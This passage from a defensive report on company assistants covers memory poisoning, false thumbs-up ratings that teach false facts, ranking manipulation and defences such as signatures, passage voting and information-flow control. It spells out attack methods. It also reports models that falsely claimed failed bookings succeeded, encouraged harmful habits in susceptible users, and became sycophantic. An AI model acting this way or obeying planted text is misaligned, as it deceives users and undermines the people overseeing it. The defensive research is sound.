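| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's abstract highlights the last column, which leaves out failures to store or retrieve the memory. With those failures included, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks that involved actions, depending on the model. For attacks on the assistant's conversational behaviour, the range was 41% to 74%. When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

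Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false memories mainly at the point of storage, often by explicitly refusing to save the statement. When it retrieved a false memory that was already stored, it still acted on that memory in 60% of related tasks. The surrounding software also affected what was stored. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all false memories about behaviour in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's products, but fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

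A simple instruction not to form memories from outside content barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false memories about behaviour. An automatically optimised instruction reduced the rate to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted the text to that instruction. For Kimi K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took attack texts that had already worked and tried them in the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. The attack can therefore work outside a laboratory, but these figures don't estimate its average success rate, because the researchers chose only texts that had succeeded before.

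### Larger memories and spreading copies

A full memory can weaken the attack. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems, all using the same language model. The researchers added one malicious text to something an agent read in its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The text influenced at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in 30% to 71% after the researchers optimised the text for each system.

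In another test, the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then influenced at least one later task in 0% to 45% of runs, and at most 5.3% of all later tasks. These figures are probably a better guide to a memory that people have used for months. An attack could still do serious damage, since a single wrong payment can be expensive.

The designs differed in how often they stored the malicious text and how often they later returned it. Mem0, which extracts individual facts, stored some form of the original text in only 61% of runs, while the others did so in about 98% or more. Graphiti nearly always stored it but returned it for only a third of later tasks, partly because its search returns short facts instead of whole conversations.

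In all five systems, the malicious content also spread to new entries. When an agent acts on a false memory, the software may save that action as a record, which then looks like a precedent. In the refund example, the assistant could store the colleague's €1,500 refund as a solved case. If an administrator deleted only the original correction, that case would still suggest that refunds above €200 need no signature.

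### A memory that withstood false feedback

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much smaller effects in *MEMBRANE*. Membrane is a safety filter that decides whether to pass a user's request to a language model. Its memory pairs descriptions of harmful requests with descriptions of similar but harmless ones, and the filter learns from feedback on its decisions. The researchers first trained it on clean examples and then falsified up to 20% of the feedback.

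False feedback that labelled harmful requests as safe raised the share of harmful requests that got through only from 2.1% to 2.5%. In a separate attack, false feedback that labelled harmless requests as dangerous raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, but could not get more than 2.5% of harmful requests through.

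The 2.5% figure is low partly because the filter seldom retrieved the false entries, and a second check removed more than a third of those it did retrieve. The filter also uses its memory only as advice, and can often recognise a request for help with a crime without a stored example. A question-answering assistant, however, depends on its store for facts such as the refund limit. The figure is therefore weak evidence that such an assistant would tolerate 20% false corrections.

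The rise in false refusals is more relevant to a company. False complaints about an assistant's correct answers on refunds could lead it to treat those answers as unreliable and stop giving them. Employees would then have to ask a colleague or guess.

### What companies have already tried

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers named the planting of promotional memories "AI Recommendation Poisoning". They found 50 prompts from 31 companies, which is good evidence that businesses are trying it, usually through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

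The count is weak evidence of success because it does not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. One prompt could have reached a single reader or thousands. A count based on email would also miss buttons that appeared only on websites.

Microsoft noted that these attempts worked better on some assistants than others, and laboratory results vary in the same way. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simple attack that hid the false memory in an invented user review. The two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer than 5% of the false memories about behaviour, while the other three models stored 62% to 79%. Those rates don't apply directly to the buttons, because a button sends the instruction as though the user had typed it, and assistants are supposed to save what their users ask them to save.

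A promotional memory in a personal assistant normally affects only the person who clicked. It can also affect colleagues if that person asks the assistant to compare suppliers and posts the slanted comparison on the company wiki. The question-answering system would then index the comparison as the employee's own work.

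## Can thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teach a model something false?

An administrator who finds a false stored correction can delete it, because it is text. But once someone has trained the model on a rating, the rating's effect lies somewhere among billions of internal numbers that nobody can read like a document.

Preference tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to give responses people rated well. Recent experiments show that it can change a model's factual knowledge, though developers have often regarded it as adjusting only tone and style. Ratings change some things much more easily than others.

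### From a click to a changed model

Many preference-tuning methods learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same question. Users of an assistant normally see one answer, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from such single ratings. In models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it matched or exceeded the performance of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons.

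Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a quantity called the loss. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, the main study of false ratings, used this version of the KTO loss:

Loss = average of 1 − σ( f × β × [ r − z₀ ] )

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z₀ = KL( π ‖ π_ref )

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x and y | The user's prompt and the answer that the model gave |
| f | The rating: +1 for thumbs-up, −1 for thumbs-down |
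| π and π_ref | The probabilities that the model assigns to answers, now and before this training began |
| r | How much more likely the rated answer has become; 0 means no change, and a negative number means it has become less likely |
| z₀ | How far the model has moved from its starting point across all possible answers to the prompt |
| β | How quickly further changes stop reducing the loss; the study used 0.1 |
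| σ | A function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up becomes more likely or an answer with a thumbs-down becomes less likely. Because the loss subtracts z₀, an answer with a thumbs-up has to gain more than the model has drifted overall, which discourages crude changes that affect everything at once.

For example, suppose the model is equally likely to answer €2,000 or €200, and a little training shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. For a thumbs-up on €2,000, r is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and z₀ is 0.020, so the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.496. For a thumbs-down on €200, r is log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223, and the loss falls to 0.494. Both ratings push the model towards €2,000. Each step is small, but training repeats it over many examples.

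The function σ flattens out at both ends, so KTO learns very little from an answer that has already become much more or much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled ratings. If somebody marks an answer as good but the model has become much less likely to give it, the rating has little effect. However, KTO may also learn little from a correct but difficult example.

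### Rewarding an answer that the rater didn't write

A rater can only score answers that the model writes. If an attacker asks the refund assistant about the limit, it will give the correct figure, €200, and the attacker will have no false answer to reward.

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' paper gets round this by asking the model to choose at random between two statements, one true and one false. The attacker then clicks thumbs-up if the model gives the false statement and thumbs-down if it gives the true one. This requires only the prompt box and the rating buttons, which any user has.

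The random choice matters because training needs some variation. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, the model gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker can reward it in a share *p* of attempts, and each reward moves the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, which is how far the probability can still rise. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, because the attacker rarely has a false answer to reward, or when *p* is 0.99, because another thumbs-up changes little.

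An attacker can easily get a model to repeat a false statement it was offered. When Hillel and colleagues asked for a random choice, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and the small open models Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr gave it 47% and 68% of the time. But the attack succeeds only if rewarding that answer also changes how the model answers ordinary questions that don't mention the choice. In a second version, the attacker therefore adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt, so that the model learns to connect it with the false answer.

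### What LLM Hypnosis found

The study first appeared in July 2025. The researchers presented a later version at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. That version includes tests with open-ended questions and with DPO.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 2,000 rated answers. 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a general public collection, and the other 200 promoted one false claim, such as that an invented African animal exists. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement, without the attacker's prompt. Before the attack, it chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time.

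| False content and form of the attack | Chosen in two-option questions | Given in open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal: random choice only | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal: random choice plus the ordinary question | 65% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal: attacker writes the training data directly | 97% | 93% |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

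The 51% in the first row is about the error rate that guessing between two options would produce. The attack had erased a strong preference for the true statement, but this figure doesn't show that the model had come to favour the false one. The 65% in the second row is better evidence that it had.

The attack also worked less well on open-ended questions. When the researchers simply asked what the animal was, the model gave the same kind of answer as before the attack, even in tests with up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports 11% for an invented animal and 8% for false news, also with large amounts of training data.

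But preference tuning can clearly implant a fact, because the attacker who wrote the training data directly got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers. Working indirectly through ratings was less effective. The ordinary rater's examples all asked the model to choose between two sentences, and most of what the model learned from them seems to have stayed tied to that kind of request.

The results were different for insecure code. The researchers rewarded programs that connect to a financial website without checking its security certificate, which would let an attacker intercept the data. With only 200 malicious examples, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. The model could already write such programs with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make leaving it out more likely, whereas a new fact about an animal has to replace what the model would otherwise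 write.

### Why ordinary ratings didn't dilute the attack

A few hundred malicious ratings can teach a model something false even when the training data also contains thousands of honest ones. The researchers tested this with false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before the attack, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to invent answers about markets. About 100 malicious examples raised that rate by a statistically significant amount. When the training data also included 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

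The exact strength of this result is uncertain because the 2026 version gives the ratio as 1 malicious example to 100 ordinary ones, which conflicts with the 2025 version. The general pattern is still plausible. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. They also cite a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and others, which found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of a model's training data.

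Honest ratings of the same question might do more to counter false ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when raters disagree about two answers to one question, a KTO update with its default settings makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, whereas DPO can, in the worst case, favour the minority's choice. In the refund example, 300 employees who approve of "€200" could outweigh 200 false ratings for "€2,000", but 300 employees who rate answers about holidays wouldn't help. The proof doesn't guarantee that the honest majority wins, because it covers two fixed answers to the same prompt, and employees phrase their questions differently.

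The training method also seems to matter. *LLM Hypnosis* concludes in its ICLR abstract that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO. With DPO, however, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. These rates are far below the 51% and 65% with KTO, and not far above the 5% before the attack. They only weakly support the claim that the vulnerability is independent of the training method.

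None of the attacks noticeably reduced the model's score on a short general-knowledge test. When the attacker wrote the data directly, for example, the score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A company that tests only general ability after retraining would probably miss the attack.

The experiments used a small, old model rather than a deployed product. A script paired the prompts, answers and ratings, so no user had to get 200 ratings past a provider's checks. The researchers also trained the model directly on the ratings, while large providers combine them with other signals. The study shows that ratings can change what a small model treats as true, but it didn't measure how many malicious ratings would do the same to a current commercial model.

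### When the raters are honest

Ratings can make a model less truthful even when nobody is attacking it. A thumbs-up records that a user was satisfied at that moment, and users can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a flight or similar service with a tool that always failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

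In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about harmful habits. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few gave good ratings when the model encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else normal advice. A check of average behaviour would therefore have found little.

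The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety training into the data, up to 75% of the total in some tests, but the harmful behaviour barely decreased. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This also avoided the bad rating and was harder for the filter to recognise.

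Language models wrote all the users' ratings, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. But the booking task resembles something a company might build. If customers rate a refund assistant before the money is due, "Your refund is on its way" will earn better ratings than "The payment system returned an error", whether or not it is true.

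### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

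OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

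The tests before the release missed the sycophancy for a related reason. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The results looked good, but the measures included the same kind of rating that the training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage.

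For a question-answering system, sycophancy is mainly an accuracy problem. An employee who writes "The limit is €2,000 now, isn't it?" needs an assistant that will disagree if the limit is different. OpenAI's account doesn't cover such factual questions, so it is unclear how much the update affected them.

### How few people rate anything

Ratings are also scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart reactions from Meta's public chatbot, where users can hold down on a message and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

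Meta used the hearts to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the probability that an answer would receive one. Meta then trained the chatbot to produce answers that scored well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. The researchers compared versions that gave the hearts moderate and aggressive weight with one that ignored them, testing each on at least a million prompts from real users.

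| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of messages to about 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The loss in helpfulness mattered much more. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and training on hearts made the model say goodbye more often. The most heavily trained version started to end conversations that users hadn't finished.

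Each false rating has more influence when honest ratings are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, 200,000 ordinary messages would produce 200 honest hearts, the same number as the malicious ratings in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. Han and colleagues also raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the reward model's training data so that the model had enough of them to learn from. This is a sensible way to handle rare examples, but it would amplify false hearts along with genuine ones. They kept adversarial examples in that data and relied on the separate safety measure to limit the damage. That measure might catch dangerous advice but miss a false refund limit, which is not unsafe in the usual sense.

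One-click buttons may attract more ratings than hearts do, but a company whose system gets a few thousand questions a month may still collect so few that one determined employee could supply most of the ratings on a subject. Limiting each person's influence would help more than collecting more ratings.

### What a company should worry about

If a company never retrains a language model itself, whether its users' data is used for training depends on its provider's terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on business workspaces by default. The company should check whether its contract treats ratings separately from conversations, since a user who clicks a feedback button may send the provider the conversation along with the rating. A company that opts out can still receive a model shaped by other people's ratings. Those ratings are unlikely to teach the model a false refund limit for one company,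 but they could make it too agreeable, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

The training runs in *LLM Hypnosis* took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so a firm that tunes its own small model could easily retrain it every week on whatever ratings have come in.

Even then, the prompt would still contain the policy page, which contradicts the false fact. The *LLM Hypnosis* tests involved no retrieval, so they don't show how often the model would ignore a retrieved document. A bad habit may be a more realistic concern than a false fact, because the insecure code results showed that ratings can easily strengthen something a model already does. If employees prefer short, confident answers, tuning could teach the assistant to stop mentioning that two documents disagree. That would help an attacker who had planted a note with the €2,000 limit, even if the attacker never submitted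 a false rating.

### Ratings that change the search ranking

A company is more likely to let ratings influence its retriever than its language model. Recommendation systems have learned from clicks, views and likes for many years, and a search system can similarly rank passages higher when users approve of the answers based on them. Williams and colleagues and Han and colleagues compare their methods to recommendation systems, but neither they nor Hillel and colleagues attacked a search ranking, so the following example illustrates the risk with invented numbers.

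Suppose the software adds a bonus to each passage's similarity score, where *u* is the number of thumbs-up and *d* the number of thumbs-down on answers that used the passage:

bonus = 0.1 × (u − d) / (u + d + 10)

In the earlier refund example, a carelessly written planted note scored 0.66 and narrowly missed the top three, behind an old ticket with 0.69. If the attacker collects ten thumbs-up for the note, it gets a bonus of 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.05. Its score rises to 0.71, so the note replaces the ticket in the top three and the model reads the note.

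The attacker can rate the note only after the system retrieves it, much as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* first has to get the false sentence from the model. This is easy, because the attacker can ask a question that closely matches the note's wording. The bonus then applies to everyone's questions. A company could prevent this by counting ratings only for questions similar to the one that was rated, although the system would then have even fewer ratings to learn from for each passage.

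Honest users can also raise the note's rank by approving a correct answer. Once the note is among the three passages, the model may still answer €200 because it relies on the policy page. When a satisfied employee clicks thumbs-up, the software credits all three passages, including the note, which contradicts the answer. Crediting only the passages that the answer cites would avoid this error, provided that the citations are accurate.

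Unlike an attack on the model, a ranking attack can only promote text that is already in the knowledge base. But it takes far less effort than retraining a model, and it raises P(retrieved), the probability that a passage is retrieved, which is low for a badly written planted passage.

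## Which documents should the system trust, and for what?

How far the system should trust a document depends on the subject of the question. A customer's ticket is good evidence that the customer is complaining about a damaged parcel, but it is poor evidence of the company's refund limit and gives an agent no authority to pay anything. A bonus for popular passages raises their rank on every question, including those for which they are poor evidence.

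A company has to decide separately whether the system may read a source, on which subjects it may rely on that source, and whether an agent may follow instructions in it. Many systems grant all three permissions together. Once a ticket is in the index, the model can receive it in the same prompt as a policy page, treat its claims as fact and follow its instructions.

| Source | May the system read it? | On what may it believe the source? | May an agent follow instructions in it? |
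|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy page | Yes | The refund limit and its exceptions | No |
| Customer's ticket | Yes, to handle the ticket or analyse complaints | What the customer reports and wants | No |
| Supplier's catalogue | Yes | The supplier's products and list prices | No |
| Colleague's correction | Yes, to pass it on for checking | That a colleague disputes the answer | No |
| Employee's request in the current session | Yes | What the employee wants | Yes, within the employee's own permissions |

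The policy page has a "no" in the last column even though the agent must respect the limit stated there. The developer decided that the agent should look up the limit on that page, so the page only supplies a value for an existing rule. No such rule would cover a new sentence on the page telling the agent to email the customer list to a supplier.

A system can decide whether to trust a text based on a record of where it came from, its agreement with other passages, the model's own knowledge, or a person who takes responsibility for it.

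### What a signature can prove

Software companies use digital signatures to check where their products' components came from. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies the same method to government knowledge bases. Each document carries a record of its source, date and trust level, along with a hash (a short code, computed from the text, that changes if anyone alters even one character). The source signs the record with a secret key, and the software rejects any new document whose signature is missing or invalid.

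RAGShield also uses the trust level in the search ranking:

adjusted score = similarity × trust^α

Trust levels range from 0.1 for unsigned documents to 1.0 for legal texts, and α controls how much trust counts. Patil set α to 1. The next table applies this weighting to the earlier refund example, with invented trust levels.

| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Adjusted score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
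| Policy page: the limit is €200 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Exception for gift cards | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Planted note: the limit is €2,000 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Old ticket about a €150 refund | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 4 |

The planted note drops from first place to third, which still puts it among the three passages the model receives. Weighting only reorders the passages, so RAGShield also sets a minimum trust level for sensitive questions. The minimum is 0.6 for financial questions, which would exclude both the note and the ticket.

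Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
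| Insider who knows the defence and adds supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

Signatures stopped every outsider but made no difference against insiders, who can sign whatever they write. A signature proves who approved a text, but not that the text is true or current. If someone in finance types €2,000 by mistake and signs the page, the signature is still valid. Last year's policy also keeps its valid signature after the limit has changed.

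The zeros for insiders in the last column are less convincing because they come from additional checks on new documents. One check flags a new document as a possible contradiction if its embedding is fairly close to that of an authoritative document but not nearly identical. This measures whether two texts cover the same subject, not whether they disagree, so an honest update to the refund policy could trigger the check as easily as a false one. Patil reports no false alarms, but appears to have tested for them with ordinary questions, not with honest new documents.

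The test was also small, and it was easy because the attacks rarely worked even without a defence. By contrast, a single CorruptRAG passage usually succeeded against a plain pipeline. Patil also used a simpler code instead of real digital signatures and simulated the competing defences.

The 17.5% in the last row is probably the most useful result for a company. The insider changed one number in each of 20 existing documents, and the checks missed these edits because they covered only new documents. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals, so methods based on embeddings would not easily have detected the changes. Comparing hashes would have, because changing €200 to €2,000 produces a completely different code. Patil therefore recommends storing the hash of every approved document and requiring a new approval after each change.

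Companies can also start without a full signing system. RAGShield allows lower levels of proof, such as checking that a file came from the expected web address or recording its hash on arrival, but it limits how much trust those documents can receive.

A partly signed collection is less safe than it looks, however. Patil derives an upper bound on the success of attackers who cannot produce valid signatures:

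success rate ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without the defence

Here *p* is the share of documents with valid signatures. If 90% have them and attacks otherwise succeed 13% of the time, the bound is 1.3%. But the bound assumes that attacks hit documents at random, and an attacker chooses the target. If the refund page is among the unsigned 10%, signatures on the other documents don't protect it.

### Letting the passages vote

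A system can also compare the passages, regardless of who wrote them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model normally reads each retrieved passage in a separate prompt and either answers or replies that it doesn't know. The software then combines the answers.

This means a planted passage can affect only one answer, however persuasive its wording. Even a CorruptRAG passage can't make the model distrust the genuine ones, because the model never reads them together.

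For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG uses a majority vote. Suppose the attacker controls *m* of the retrieved passages. The correct answer is certain to win if, among the honest passages alone,

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > m

The next table applies this rule to the refund limit.

| Retrieved passages | Lead among honest passages | Final vote, €200 to €2,000 | Is €200 certain to win? |
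|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest, all stating €200; one planted | 9 | 9 to 1 | Yes |
| Nine honest, only two mentioning the limit; one planted | 2 | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| One honest; one planted | 1 | 1 to 1 | No |
| One honest; two planted | 1 | 1 to 2 | No |

One planted passage can't change the answer when nine honest passages agree. But if the limit appears only on the policy page, one planted note creates a tie and two determine the answer. Retrieving more passages doesn't help, because passages about other subjects don't count towards the answer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can work unless the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones, since even a person could not tell which to believe from the text alone.

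Most questions to an assistant are not multiple choice, so RobustRAG also has a version for short written answers. It extracts keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that appear a minimum number of times. With the study's settings, that minimum is 0.2 × *n* or 3, whichever is smaller, where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages as input.

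If all nine honest passages and the planted one produce an answer, *n* is 10 and a keyword must appear at least twice. "€2,000" appears only once, so the software drops it. If only the policy page and the planted note produce an answer, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.4, so the software keeps both amounts. The model must then choose between "€200" and "€2,000" from a list that doesn't show which one came from the finance department, although that would have settled the question. A claim that appears once is dropped only when at least six passages produce an answer.

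Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several collections, with ten results from Google Search and one planted passage per question. For short answers, they could prove that 26% to 38% of answers would be correct whatever the attacker wrote. Accuracy was higher under the two attacks they ran, at 51% to 72%. Those attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% against a pipeline without RobustRAG. The guarantee is still valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But web searches often return several pages with the same fact, and a search of company policies may not.

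Reading passages separately has another drawback when an answer depends on more than one of them, as when one gives the refund limit and another gives the exception for gift cards. Xiang and colleagues studied mainly questions that a single passage can answer, and leave combining passages to future work.

### Filtering out passages that resemble one another

When an attacker generates several planted passages for one question, their embeddings tend to lie unusually close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a suspiciously tight group. It also measures how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding honest passages grouped with a planted one. In a second stage, the language model writes what it can about the question without using the passages, compares this with the remaining passages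 and chooses the more reliable source.

The table shows how often attacks using one planted PoisonedRAG passage succeeded against GPT-4o in the tests. Astute RAG is an earlier defence that also uses the model's own knowledge.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 39% | 24% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 27% | 28% | 22% |
| TrustRAG, grouping only | 46% | 35% | 24% |
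| TrustRAG, both stages | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Astute RAG | 22% | 6% | 13% |

The grouping stage did almost nothing against a single planted passage, because there were no similar passages to group it with. It worked much better against five, reducing the attack's success rate from 98% to 6% on Natural Questions with the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The same stage might cause trouble in a company, where genuine documents also resemble one another. A refund policy may exist as a web page, a PDF and an attachment to a training course, all with nearly the same wording. A filter that treats close copies as suspect could remove all three and leave a planted note that resembles no other document. Zhou and colleagues tested public question collections, so the size of this problem in companies is unknown.

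The two studies also disagree about how much voting reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG was usually about as accurate as a plain pipeline on short questions. Zhou and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that accuracy fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. A company would have to measure the effect on its own questions.

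### What the model already knows

TrustRAG's second stage and Astute RAG both use what the model learned in training as an additional source of evidence. As Korn describes it, Astute RAG sorts the retrieved passages and the model's knowledge into groups that agree or conflict, then selects the most reliable group. If a planted passage gives the wrong chief executive for a well-known company, the model may detect the mistake.

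In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG, planted passages filled the retrieved set. Using only the grouping stage, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 67% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, compared with 70% without any documents. The filter had removed most of the text, so the model was probably answering from memory. This indicates how much TrustRAG depends on what the model already knows.

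The model has no such memory of an internal refund limit. If the filter removes everything, the model can only guess or decline to answer. If the planted note and the policy page both remain, its general knowledge gives little reason to prefer €200 to €2,000, since both are plausible.

The model's knowledge can even be harmful when a company has changed a public fact. For example, if the model learned last year's price of a product from the company's website, the new price list will conflict with it, and a defence that relies on the model's memory may reject the correct document.

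The method is still useful for public facts, such as tax rates, units of measurement or the name of a public authority. It might also catch a limit so absurd that no company would set it. The figures for Astute RAG need some caution because, for Llama 3.1 8B, its MS-MARCO row is identical to another method's HotpotQA row, which suggests a copying error in the paper. The GPT-4o figures in the table above don't come from those rows.

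### A person who answers for the text

When only one page states a rule, neither other documents nor the model's memory can confirm it, so someone who knows the rule has to check it. A company can name an owner for each important subject and require the owner's approval before the system uses new or changed text to answer questions. This would have caught the insider's edits in Patil's test, unless the insider was the owner.

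The approval has to come from this owner, whereas in SAP's shared memory it comes from the contributor. The owner should also see exactly what changed. If one amount in a ten-page policy has been altered, a reviewer who gets the whole document will probably miss it, but one who gets the line "€200 → €2,000" probably won't.

The time spent on approval depends mostly on how much text needs it. Suppose 500 pages, tickets and messages change every week and each takes three minutes to review. That is 25 hours a week, or 1,300 a year, and the reviewers would soon start approving without reading. If the company instead reviews 400 important rules once a year, at 15 minutes each, that takes 100 hours a year, plus the time for changes in between. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies discussed here measured how long such reviews take or how many errors the reviewers catch. But the difference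 is large enough to suggest that a company should review rules and leave the rest of its text unapproved, as long as the system doesn't use that text to answer questions about the rules.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A company can't have an owner approve each customer's ticket before an agent reads it, but it can prevent the ticket from determining what the agent does. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation formulated a rule for protecting reliable data. Under his rule, a program at a high level of integrity may not read data from a lower level, and a program at a low level may not write to a higher one. A looser version lets a program read lower-level data but lowers the program's own level as soon as it does.

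Information-flow control puts this idea into practice by labelling each piece of data and passing the label on to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built for agents at Microsoft. In its simplest form, FIDES labels each text as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. Before the agent calls a tool with serious consequences, such as one that sends money, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

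A second set of labels records who may read each text. If Anna and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The software can then stop the agent from emailing the summary to Anna, even if the agent fails to identify the summary as confidential.

Applied strictly, the first rule would block every refund once the agent had opened a ticket. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The software stores the ticket under a name, such as "ticket 1", and the planning model sees only that name. It can have a second model read the ticket, but that model has no tools and can be limited to a fixed set of answers. A refund could then proceed like this:

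1. An employee asks the agent to process a ticket, and the software stores the ticket's text as untrusted.
2. The second model reads the text and answers only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the customer wants a refund.
3. The planning model receives that one word and looks up the order in the finance system and the limit on the policy page.
4. The software allows the payment if the amount matches the order, is within the limit and goes back to the card that the customer paid with.

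The attacker can still make the answer "yes". That does little damage here, since any customer may ask for a refund on their own order. If the question were "Has a manager approved this?", a false "yes" would be all the attacker needed. Restricting the answer to one word is therefore safe only if a false answer would be harmless and the company gets all other information from records that outsiders can't change.

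Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks and injection attacks. The table shows how many attacks actually succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
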